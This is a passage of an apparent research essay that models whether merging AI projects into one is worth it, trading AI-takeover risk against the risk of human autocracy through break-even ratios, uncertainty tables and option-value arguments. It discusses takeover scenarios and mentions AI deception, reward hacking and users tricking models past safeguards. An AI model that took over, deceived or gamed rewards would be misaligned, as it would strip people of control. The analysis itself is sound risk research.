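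Other people have given a takeover risk and a view of r, but no probability of autocracy. For them, we can calculate how low they would have to think c is, with several projects, before they should favor the same merger. In 2024, Barnett put his overall chance of doom at not much above 10%, and his views on unaligned AI translate to an r of about 1.7. He should favor the merger only if he thinks c is below about 9%. Davidson, whose Forethought note puts the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, leans toward an r of 0.7 to 1. He should favor the merger only if he thinks c is below about 4% or 5%, or lower still if he puts the chance of AI takeover well under 10%.

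Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has come closer than the others to estimating Δa. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024), he guessed that a one-year pause around the time of AGI would raise the chance of a good outcome by at least 10 percentage points, and would bring about half the benefit of a ten-year pause. If a merger were the only way to get that year, and the whole gain came from preventing AI takeover, the merger could add 10 points of autocracy risk and still break even at r = 1. His most ambitious proposal in the same discussion was a single AGI project under the United Nations, with many countries watching its work and voting on each major training run.

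### How much weight the numbers can bear

"Doom" has no agreed meaning. People often cite Amodei's figure of 25% as his chance of doom, but he was talking about things going very badly with AI, which could include a takeover by AI or by people. If 4 points of someone's 10% chance of doom come from dictatorship, a0 is 6%, and a merger that removes a quarter of that risk removes 1.5 points instead of 2.5. Using 10% for a0 would also count the risk of dictatorship twice, in both a and h.

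A reader of Tabarrok's essay pointed out that the relevant figure for decisions about AGI is the risk if someone builds it. A person who gives a 10% chance of doom overall, but only a 50% chance that anyone builds AGI in the period, puts the risk at 20% if AGI is built.

Most of the figures also come from very few people. Caplan is one economist, the 0.3% is a quick calculation by people who call themselves very unsure, and the guesses about chief executives come from one small team whose members differ by a factor of ten. People who expect a catastrophe are more likely to study it and publish a number, so the published estimates are probably higher than those of equally informed people who went into other work. Forecasters' peers can also distort their sense of what counts as a high probability. One safety researcher said that a 10% to 20% chance of AI takeover had come to feel fairly low,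 partly because the researcher's own estimate used to be much higher and partly because so many others in the debate were more pessimistic.

Greenblatt has a good forecasting record, and thezvi reports that he placed second among 413 entries in a 2025 contest on AI. This is evidence that he understands how quickly AI is improving, but much weaker evidence that he can forecast takeover, which has never happened and forecasts of which could not be scored afterward in the usual way. A safe transition to AGI would favor a forecaster who had put the risk at 7% over one who had put it at 75% by less than four to one. Someone who had started out ten times as confident in the 75% forecaster as in the other should therefore still favor the 75% forecaster.

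### Whether people with low and high estimates are still allies

In the discussion of Tabarrok's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that people who put the risk of doom at about 10% had been natural allies of people who put it above 80%, but might no longer be. He thought the regulation that the more worried group considers sufficient had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe through totalitarianism. It might also put governments in charge of alignment when companies would do it better. He wasn't sure how large these risks were, but thought they were plausibly large enough to divide the two groups.

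The break-even rule supports his case for strong measures. Suppose a policy halves the risk of AI takeover but raises c from 5% to 15%. Someone who starts from a 10% risk of takeover should support it only if r is above about 2, while someone who starts from 80% should support it if r is above about 0.2. If r is between those values, the first person should oppose the policy and the second should support it, even if they agree about what it does and how bad each outcome would be. If the government's poor alignment work also added 3 points of takeover risk, the first person's break-even r would rise to 4.7, while the second person's would hardly change.

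Kokotajlo asked in reply which rules Ngo had in mind. He doesn't favor AI regulation in general and worries about regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage. A pause that exempted the biggest companies would concentrate power without slowing the most dangerous work. At a minimum, he proposes that developers tell the public what their internal systems can do, which would make a secret AGI project impossible. Like other measures that lower both risks, this should appeal to people worried about either one.

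Another participant thought people should choose allies by the policies they want, not by how worried they are. He listed licensing, mandatory technical standards and emergency preparedness among the options between almost no regulation and a full pause.

Barnett agreed with Ngo and added that delaying AI has a downside, which matters more to people with low risk estimates. About 0.7% of the world's people die each year, and advanced AI might prevent many of those deaths. For someone who cares mainly about people alive today, a one-year pause has to lower the risk of AI killing everyone by more than 0.7 points. If a takeover would kill only half of them, as Greenblatt guesses, the pause has to lower takeover risk by 1.4 points. Barnett found it plausible that a pause could lower the risk of AI killing everyone by more than 0.7 points, but doubted the reasons people had given for expecting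 it to make AI safer. With a total risk of around 10%, he also found it hard to believe that any measure could remove 10 points.

Some of the disagreement was about values. One participant held that extinction is preferable to a stagnant totalitarian state, which means an r below 1, and expected that a selective pause would leave AGI in the hands of a few closed projects. Wei Dai, whose parents lived under totalitarianism and who arguably did too, supports a pause partly because he thinks AGI makes totalitarianism more likely and wants more time to prevent it. In his view a pause lowers both risks, so he can support it at any value of r.

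## How sensitive the comparison is to each input

Published estimates of the inputs differ by factors of ten or more, so a conclusion based on one set may not hold for another. In the worked example, a single project cuts the risk of AI takeover from 20% to 15%. At a badness ratio (r) of 2, it breaks even if it adds 10 points of autocracy risk. The table changes one input at a time, using ranges from the estimates and invented examples in earlier sections.

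| Input | Low end | High end | Most Δh allowed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badness ratio r | 0.7, from Davidson's leaning | 9, from Greenblatt's view of AI rule, if autocracy keeps 90% of the value | 3.5 to 45 |
| Takeover risk with several projects, if a merger removes a quarter of it | 1.5%, from the superforecasters | 75%, from the racing scenario that Gan used | 0.8 to 38 |
| Share of a 20% takeover risk that a merger removes | A fortieth | Nine-tenths, from Gan's model with unlimited delay | 1 to 36 |
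| Other effects of a merger (e) | −2 points | +1 point | 6 to 12 |
| Pre-emption term φ | −0.2 | 0.15 | 7 to 14 |
| Conditional concentration risk with several projects (c0) | 2% | 20% | 10 throughout |

The limit on Δh equals r × Δa, so a given percentage change in either r or Δa changes the limit by the same percentage. The input with the widest range, measured as a ratio, therefore has the most influence. The takeover risk varies by a factor of 50, the share removed by a factor of 36, and r by a factor of 13. The pre-emption term and the other effects change the limit by a factor of two at most.

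The table shows the limit on how much autocracy risk a merger may add, while c0 affects how much it would add, so c0 matters more than the last row suggests. If a merger raises the conditional risk by half, it adds about 1 point of autocracy risk when c0 is 2% and 9.5 points when c0 is 20%, which is just inside the limit of 10.

Changing one input at a time also understates how far apart people can be, because one person can hold extreme views on several inputs. Someone with an r of 0.7 who thinks a merger removes 2.5% of the misalignment risk would allow a third of a percentage point of added autocracy risk. For someone with an r of 9 who thinks it removes 90%, the limit is above 100 percentage points, so any merger would be acceptable.

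### Changing all the inputs together

A person who is uncertain about all three inputs at once needs a different calculation. Suppose the median estimates are r = 2, Δa = 5 points and Δh = 5 points, and each input has a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. Suppose the spread is a factor of 3 for r and a factor of 2 for each of the others. A spread of a factor of 2 means there is about a two-thirds chance that the true value is between half the median and twice the median. These assumptions are illustrative.

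A merger is the better choice when r × Δa / Δh is above 1, or equivalently when ln r + ln Δa − ln Δh is above 0. If the inputs are independent, the variance of this sum is the sum of the variances of the three logarithms, each of which is the square of the logarithm of that input's spread.

| Input | Median | Range within one standard deviation | Variance of the logarithm | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
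| r | 2 | 0.67 to 6 | 1.21 | 56% |
| Δa | 5 points | 2.5 to 10 points | 0.48 | 22% |
| Δh | 5 points | 2.5 to 10 points | 0.48 | 22% |
| Total | | | 2.17 | 100% |

The sum has a median of ln 2, or 0.69, and a standard deviation of √2.17, or 1.47. The break-even point of 0 is therefore 0.47 standard deviations below the median. If the sum follows a bell curve, a merger has about a 68% probability of coming out ahead on these assumptions.

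Uncertainty about r accounts for more than half of the variance, but the comparison would remain uncertain even if r were known exactly. If r were 2, the probability would rise only to 76%.

The ranking of the inputs depends on the spread assigned to each. The first table gives Δa a wider range than r, and someone who took that disagreement over Δa seriously might assign it a spread of a factor of 4. Δa would then account for 53% of the variance and r for 33%, but the probability that a merger comes out ahead would fall only to 64%.

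### Why 68% does not settle the expected value

A policy with a 68% chance of being right can still be a bad one if the loss from being wrong is large enough. For example, a policy with a 68% chance of gaining 1 point and a 32% chance of losing 5 loses about 0.9 points on average. One commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* complained that readers were similarly confusing probability with expected value by reading "might be worse" in the title as "will be worse in expectation".

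The average gain from the merger depends on the unit of loss. Lognormal distributions have long upper tails, so their averages exceed their medians. The average of r is 3.7, and the averages of Δa and Δh are both 6.4 points. If the loss from autocracy is the unit, the merger removes 23 points of loss on average (3.7 × 6.4) and adds 6.4, a net gain of about 17.

If the loss from AI takeover is the unit, the merger removes 6.4 points, and the added autocracy risk counts for Δh divided by r. The average of 1/r is 0.91, so the added loss is 5.8 points and the net gain is only about half a point. If the median r were 1.5 instead of 2, the merger would still come out ahead 61% of the time and show a large average gain in the first unit, but it would show an average loss of 1.4 points in units of takeover loss.

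### The unit problem

A simpler example shows the error. Suppose r is equally likely to be 10 or 0.1, and a merger removes 5 percentage points of takeover risk and adds 5 of autocracy risk.

- If autocracy always has a loss of 1, AI takeover has a loss of 10 or 0.1, which averages 5.05. The merger removes about 25 points of loss and adds 5, so it looks excellent.
- If AI takeover always has a loss of 1, autocracy has a loss of 10 or 0.1, which also averages 5.05. The merger removes 5 points of loss and adds about 25, so it looks terrible.

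Both calculations use the same beliefs, but each treats one loss as known and puts all the uncertainty into the other. The outcome with the uncertain loss therefore always looks worse on average.

This is a version of the two envelopes problem, a puzzle in which one envelope holds twice as much money as the other and careless averaging makes it seem better to keep switching envelopes forever. Brian Tomasik described a moral version in Reducing Suffering's *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty*. Someone can spare either one human or two elephants from pain, and thinks it equally likely that every animal counts the same and that animals count in proportion to their neurons. Tomasik assumes that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human. With the human as the unit, helping the elephants is worth 2 or 1/2, an average of 5/4, so the elephants should get the help.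 With the two elephants together as the unit, helping the human is also worth an average of 5/4, so the human should get the help.

A common scale removes the contradiction. *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights*, which defends a project by the research group Rethink Priorities to compare the welfare of different species, illustrates this with temperature. Converting between Celsius and Fahrenheit requires only one temperature at which the scales agree and one temperature difference measured on both. The project gives humans a value of 1 and nonexistence a value of 0 under every theory, so only the values of other animals vary.

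The equivalent here is to give shared control a value of 1 and an empty world a value of 0, whatever turns out to be true about either takeover. If no future is worse than an empty world, r = 10 could mean that AI takeover loses 1 and autocracy loses 0.1, and r = 0.1 that AI takeover loses 0.1 and autocracy loses 1. If the two cases are equally likely, each loss averages 0.55, the ratio of the averages is 1, and the merger exactly breaks even.

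The ratios alone don't determine this answer. If r = 0.1 meant that AI takeover loses 0.05 and autocracy 0.5, the average losses would be 0.525 and 0.30, and the merger would be the better choice. *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights* makes the same point about two charities whose relative effectiveness is uncertain. A donor who learns the correct ratio still has to decide whether one charity is better than expected or the other is worse than expected. Anyone who gives a range for r should therefore say how bad each takeover would be in the low and high cases.

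The joint calculation can also use the common scale. Suppose the worse of the two takeovers always causes a total loss. With r distributed as before, the average loss is 0.89 for AI takeover and 0.56 for autocracy. The ratio is 1.6, so the merger is worthwhile on average, by a margin between those in the two earlier results.

Averaging the losses before taking the ratio, as recommended earlier, also keeps a small chance of a nearly harmless dictatorship from dominating the result. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* gives a related reason to use humans as the unit when comparing species. A chicken might not matter at all, and dividing by a value that might be zero makes the average infinite or undefined. The paper also argues that people know the value of their own experiences directly and understand a chicken's only by comparison. By that reasoning, shared control is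 a better unit than either takeover because it is most like the world people already know.

### When the disagreement is moral

Tomasik thinks a common scale solves the problem only for uncertainty about facts, such as whether an AI would keep people alive or whether a dictator would stay cruel once he was safe. The scale doesn't work for moral questions, such as how much suffering counts against happiness, because two moral theories may not share a unit. Multiplying every value in a theory by 1,000 changes none of its recommendations but lets it dominate an average across theories.

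Unlikely futures worse than extinction show how much this can matter. An earlier calculation gave an r of about 1 for a 1% chance that autocracy leads to a future worth −M, with M equally likely to be 1 or 100. It set the value of shared control at 1 in both cases. If the two values of M come from different moral views, the calculation could instead treat the terrible future as equally bad under both.

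| What has the same value under both views | Average loss from AI takeover | Average loss from autocracy | r | Most Δh allowed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared control, at 1 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.0 | 5 |
| The terrible future, at −1 | 0.505 | 0.265 | 1.9 | 9.5 |

In the second row, shared control is worth only 0.01 under the view that suffering matters more, so that view has little influence on the average. Choosing between the rows means deciding how much is at stake under each moral view, which facts about AI or dictators cannot settle.

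*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which studies how to train an AI agent that is unsure which ethical theory is right, runs into the same difficulty. It suggests averaging the theories that share a scale and finding another procedure for the rest. Tomasik prefers an imaginary parliament in which each moral view gets seats and the delegates bargain. Charitable donors can split their money between two factions, but a government can't easily half-merge the AI companies. The factions could still agree on conditions. For instance, the faction more afraid of dictators might accept a merger in return for outside evaluators and a veto for allied governments.

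### Doubt about the direction of Δa

The 68% figure depends on the assumption that a merger would make AI takeover less likely, because a lognormal distribution is never negative. Forethought is unsure that a merger would, since centralization might intensify the race with China. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, a project that Washington presents as a bid to beat China could start a full-scale race.

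A merger might raise takeover risk by 3 points instead of lowering it. If the chance of that is above about 27%, the merger is more likely than not to be a mistake, because it is the better choice in only 68% of the remaining cases.

The expected value depends on the average Δa. If the merger adds 5 points of autocracy risk and either removes 5 points of misalignment risk or adds 3, it breaks even at r = 2 when the chance of adding misalignment risk is 31%, and at r = 10 when that chance is 56%. Above 62.5%, the average Δa is negative and no value of r can justify the merger.

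Some people are also unsure whether Δh is positive or negative. Someone might think a merger has a 20% chance of lowering autocracy risk by 3 points, because it would take AI away from a few company owners, and an 80% chance of raising it by 5. Their average Δh is 3.4 points, so a merger that removes 5 points of takeover risk is worthwhile at any r above 0.68.

### Inputs that move together

Δa and Δh may rise together, because the same monopoly that ends the race also removes the rivals who could expose an abuse. If their logarithms had a correlation of 0.8, much of their variation would cancel out in the ratio. The probability that a merger comes out ahead would rise only from 68% to 72%, and r would account for 86% of the variance. Δa and Δh could also move in opposite directions, since a competent government would probably make a project safer and limit its power better. A correlation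 of −0.5 would lower the probability only to 66%.

Correlations that involve the difficulty of alignment matter more. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques, and their foreseeable improvements, plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. So if alignment turns out to be easy, a merger would remove less AI takeover risk, and the risk that someone uses obedient AI to seize power would be higher. An AI that did take over would also probably have better values. The next table gives invented figures for two equally likely worlds. The last row is in hundredths of the value of shared control.

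| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover risk removed by a merger | 1 point | 9 points |
| Autocracy risk added | 8 points | 2 points |
| Loss from AI takeover | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Loss from autocracy | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Net effect of a merger | −2.8 | +8.2 |

The average net effect is +2.7. Averaging each row first gives Δa = 5 points, Δh = 5 points, and losses of 0.7 and 0.4, for an estimated net effect of only +1.5. This understates the benefit because the merger removes the most takeover risk in the world where a takeover would be worst. The +2.7 average also doesn't show that the merger is clearly good in one world and clearly bad in the other.

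### The tail as a switch

It is better to run the calculation with and without the tail of futures worse than extinction than to blend it into the spread for r, because a small change in its probability can make it either irrelevant or decisive. In the joint calculation, with autocracy keeping half the value of shared control and M at 100, there are three cases:

- With no tail, the median r is 2 and a merger comes out ahead 68% of the time.
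- If only autocracy has a 1% chance of the terrible future, the median r is 0.66 and the merger comes out ahead 39% of the time.
- If AI takeover also has a 1% chance of it, the median r is 1.33 and the merger comes out ahead 58% of the time.

Anyone who already widened the spread for r to account for this tail should leave the switch off to avoid counting the tail twice. The second case sets r to 0.66, about one standard deviation below the original median of 2.

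### The value of waiting

The break-even rule leaves out the option of waiting, and the example of easy and hard alignment shows what that option could be worth. OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* describes a similar choice, in which a government can preserve a forest or turn it into farmland. It can clear the forest later, but it can't bring back the original forest afterward. In one illustration, keeping the forest is worth 320 if it proves ecologically valuable and 60 if it doesn't, while waiting and then farming is worth 140 either way. A government that waits to find out can therefore keep the forest in the first case and farm it in the second. The gain from waiting depends on the future being uncertain, the decision being hard to reverse, and people learning something in the meantime.

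All three could apply to a merger. Hastings-Woodhouse lists some evidence people might collect. If deception and reward hacking remained hard to fix, or if users could still easily trick models into ignoring their safeguards, alignment would look harder. If the remedies kept working as models grew, it would look easier. In the example, merging now is worth 2.7 on average. A government that waited until it knew whether alignment was hard would merge only if it was, gaining 8.2 half the time, or 4.1 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 1.4 more than merging now, as long as the delay itself does no harm.

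Waiting would be worth less if companies raced in the meantime. If the delay meant that a merger in the hard world removed 7 points of takeover risk instead of 9, waiting would be worth 3.1, still 0.4 more than merging now. If the merger removed only 6 points, waiting would be worth 2.6, slightly less than merging now.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proves, without assuming risk aversion, that someone who has already decided to wait does at least as well, on average, by choosing after the facts come in as by choosing on today's averages. The value of learning after a decision to wait is therefore never negative. In the case where the delay forfeits 2 points, a later decision based only on averages would be worth 1.7, and learning adds 1.4. But waiting was only 0.4 better than merging now, because the delay itself loses 1.0. Hanemann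 (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, separates the value of learning after a decision to wait from the value of information in the decision as a whole. Using the former in place of the latter would make waiting look better than it is.

The advantage of waiting also depends on whether a government could break up the project. If a government had a 50% chance of doing so in time when alignment proved easy, merging now would be worth 3.4 instead of 2.7, which is more than the 3.1 from waiting when the delay loses 2 points. A breakup would be nearly impossible if the project had become a world government in practice. But Forethought also describes a future in which bottlenecks slow AI progress and competitors soon catch up. A merger would then be much easier to undo, though it would also matter less.

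Waiting can also have irreversible effects. The OECD manual gives the example of climate change, where a government that delays to avoid unrecoverable spending also allows warming that no one can undo. Here, losing control of AI during the delay would be permanent. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a central project that recognized it was failing to align its AI might be able to halt before a catastrophe, while racing companies have less freedom to do so. That ability is part of Δa, so adding it to an estimate that already includes it would count it twice.

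The OECD manual cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of keeping options open justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than estimating the ordinary costs and benefits correctly. The example here is similar, since learning adds at most 1.4, whereas the effect of the merger itself ranges from −2.8 to 8.2.

### Beliefs that change the verdict

The last table uses invented estimates for two people, a supporter and an opponent of a merger. The supporter's estimates are the medians from the joint calculation, which are r = 2, Δa = 5 points and Δh = 5 points. The opponent's are r = 1, Δa = 1 point and Δh = 4 points. Each row changes one estimate and keeps the others fixed.

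| Belief | The supporter should oppose a merger if | The opponent should support one if |
|---|---|---|
| Badness ratio r | It is below 1 | It is above 4 |
| Misalignment reduction Δa | It is below 2.5 points | It is above 4 points |
| Takeover risk with several projects, if a merger removes a quarter of it | It is below 10% | It is above 16% |
| Added concentration Δh | It is above 10 points | It is below 1 point |
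| Other effects e | They are worse than −2.5 points | They are better than +3 points |
| Pre-emption term φ | It is below −0.5 | It is above 0.75 |
| Chance that a merger adds 3 points of takeover risk instead of removing any | It is above 31% | No value would change the verdict |
| Chance that autocracy leads to a future worth −100 | It is above 0.5% | No value would change the verdict |

Some of these changes are well within the range of published views. Any one of three would reverse the supporter's verdict: Davidson's leaning, the superforecasters' estimate of takeover risk, or Forethought's expectation that centralizing would not significantly reduce takeover risk. A pre-emption term below −0.5 is harder to believe, because attempts at autocracy would have to cause at least one extra AI takeover for every two lasting dictatorships.

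The row on other effects is easier to overlook, but restricted access to advanced AI could flip the supporter's verdict if it made shared control about 3% less valuable.

The opponent's position is sturdier because any single input would have to change by a factor of four to reverse it. Even so, with the same spreads as before, the opponent should think there is a 17% chance that a merger would be better.

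Small errors can also add up. The two sides of the rule are equal if the supporter's r is 1.5 instead of 2, the merger removes 4 points of takeover risk instead of 5, and it adds 6 points of autocracy risk instead of 5. Each of these estimates differs from the original by no more than a quarter.
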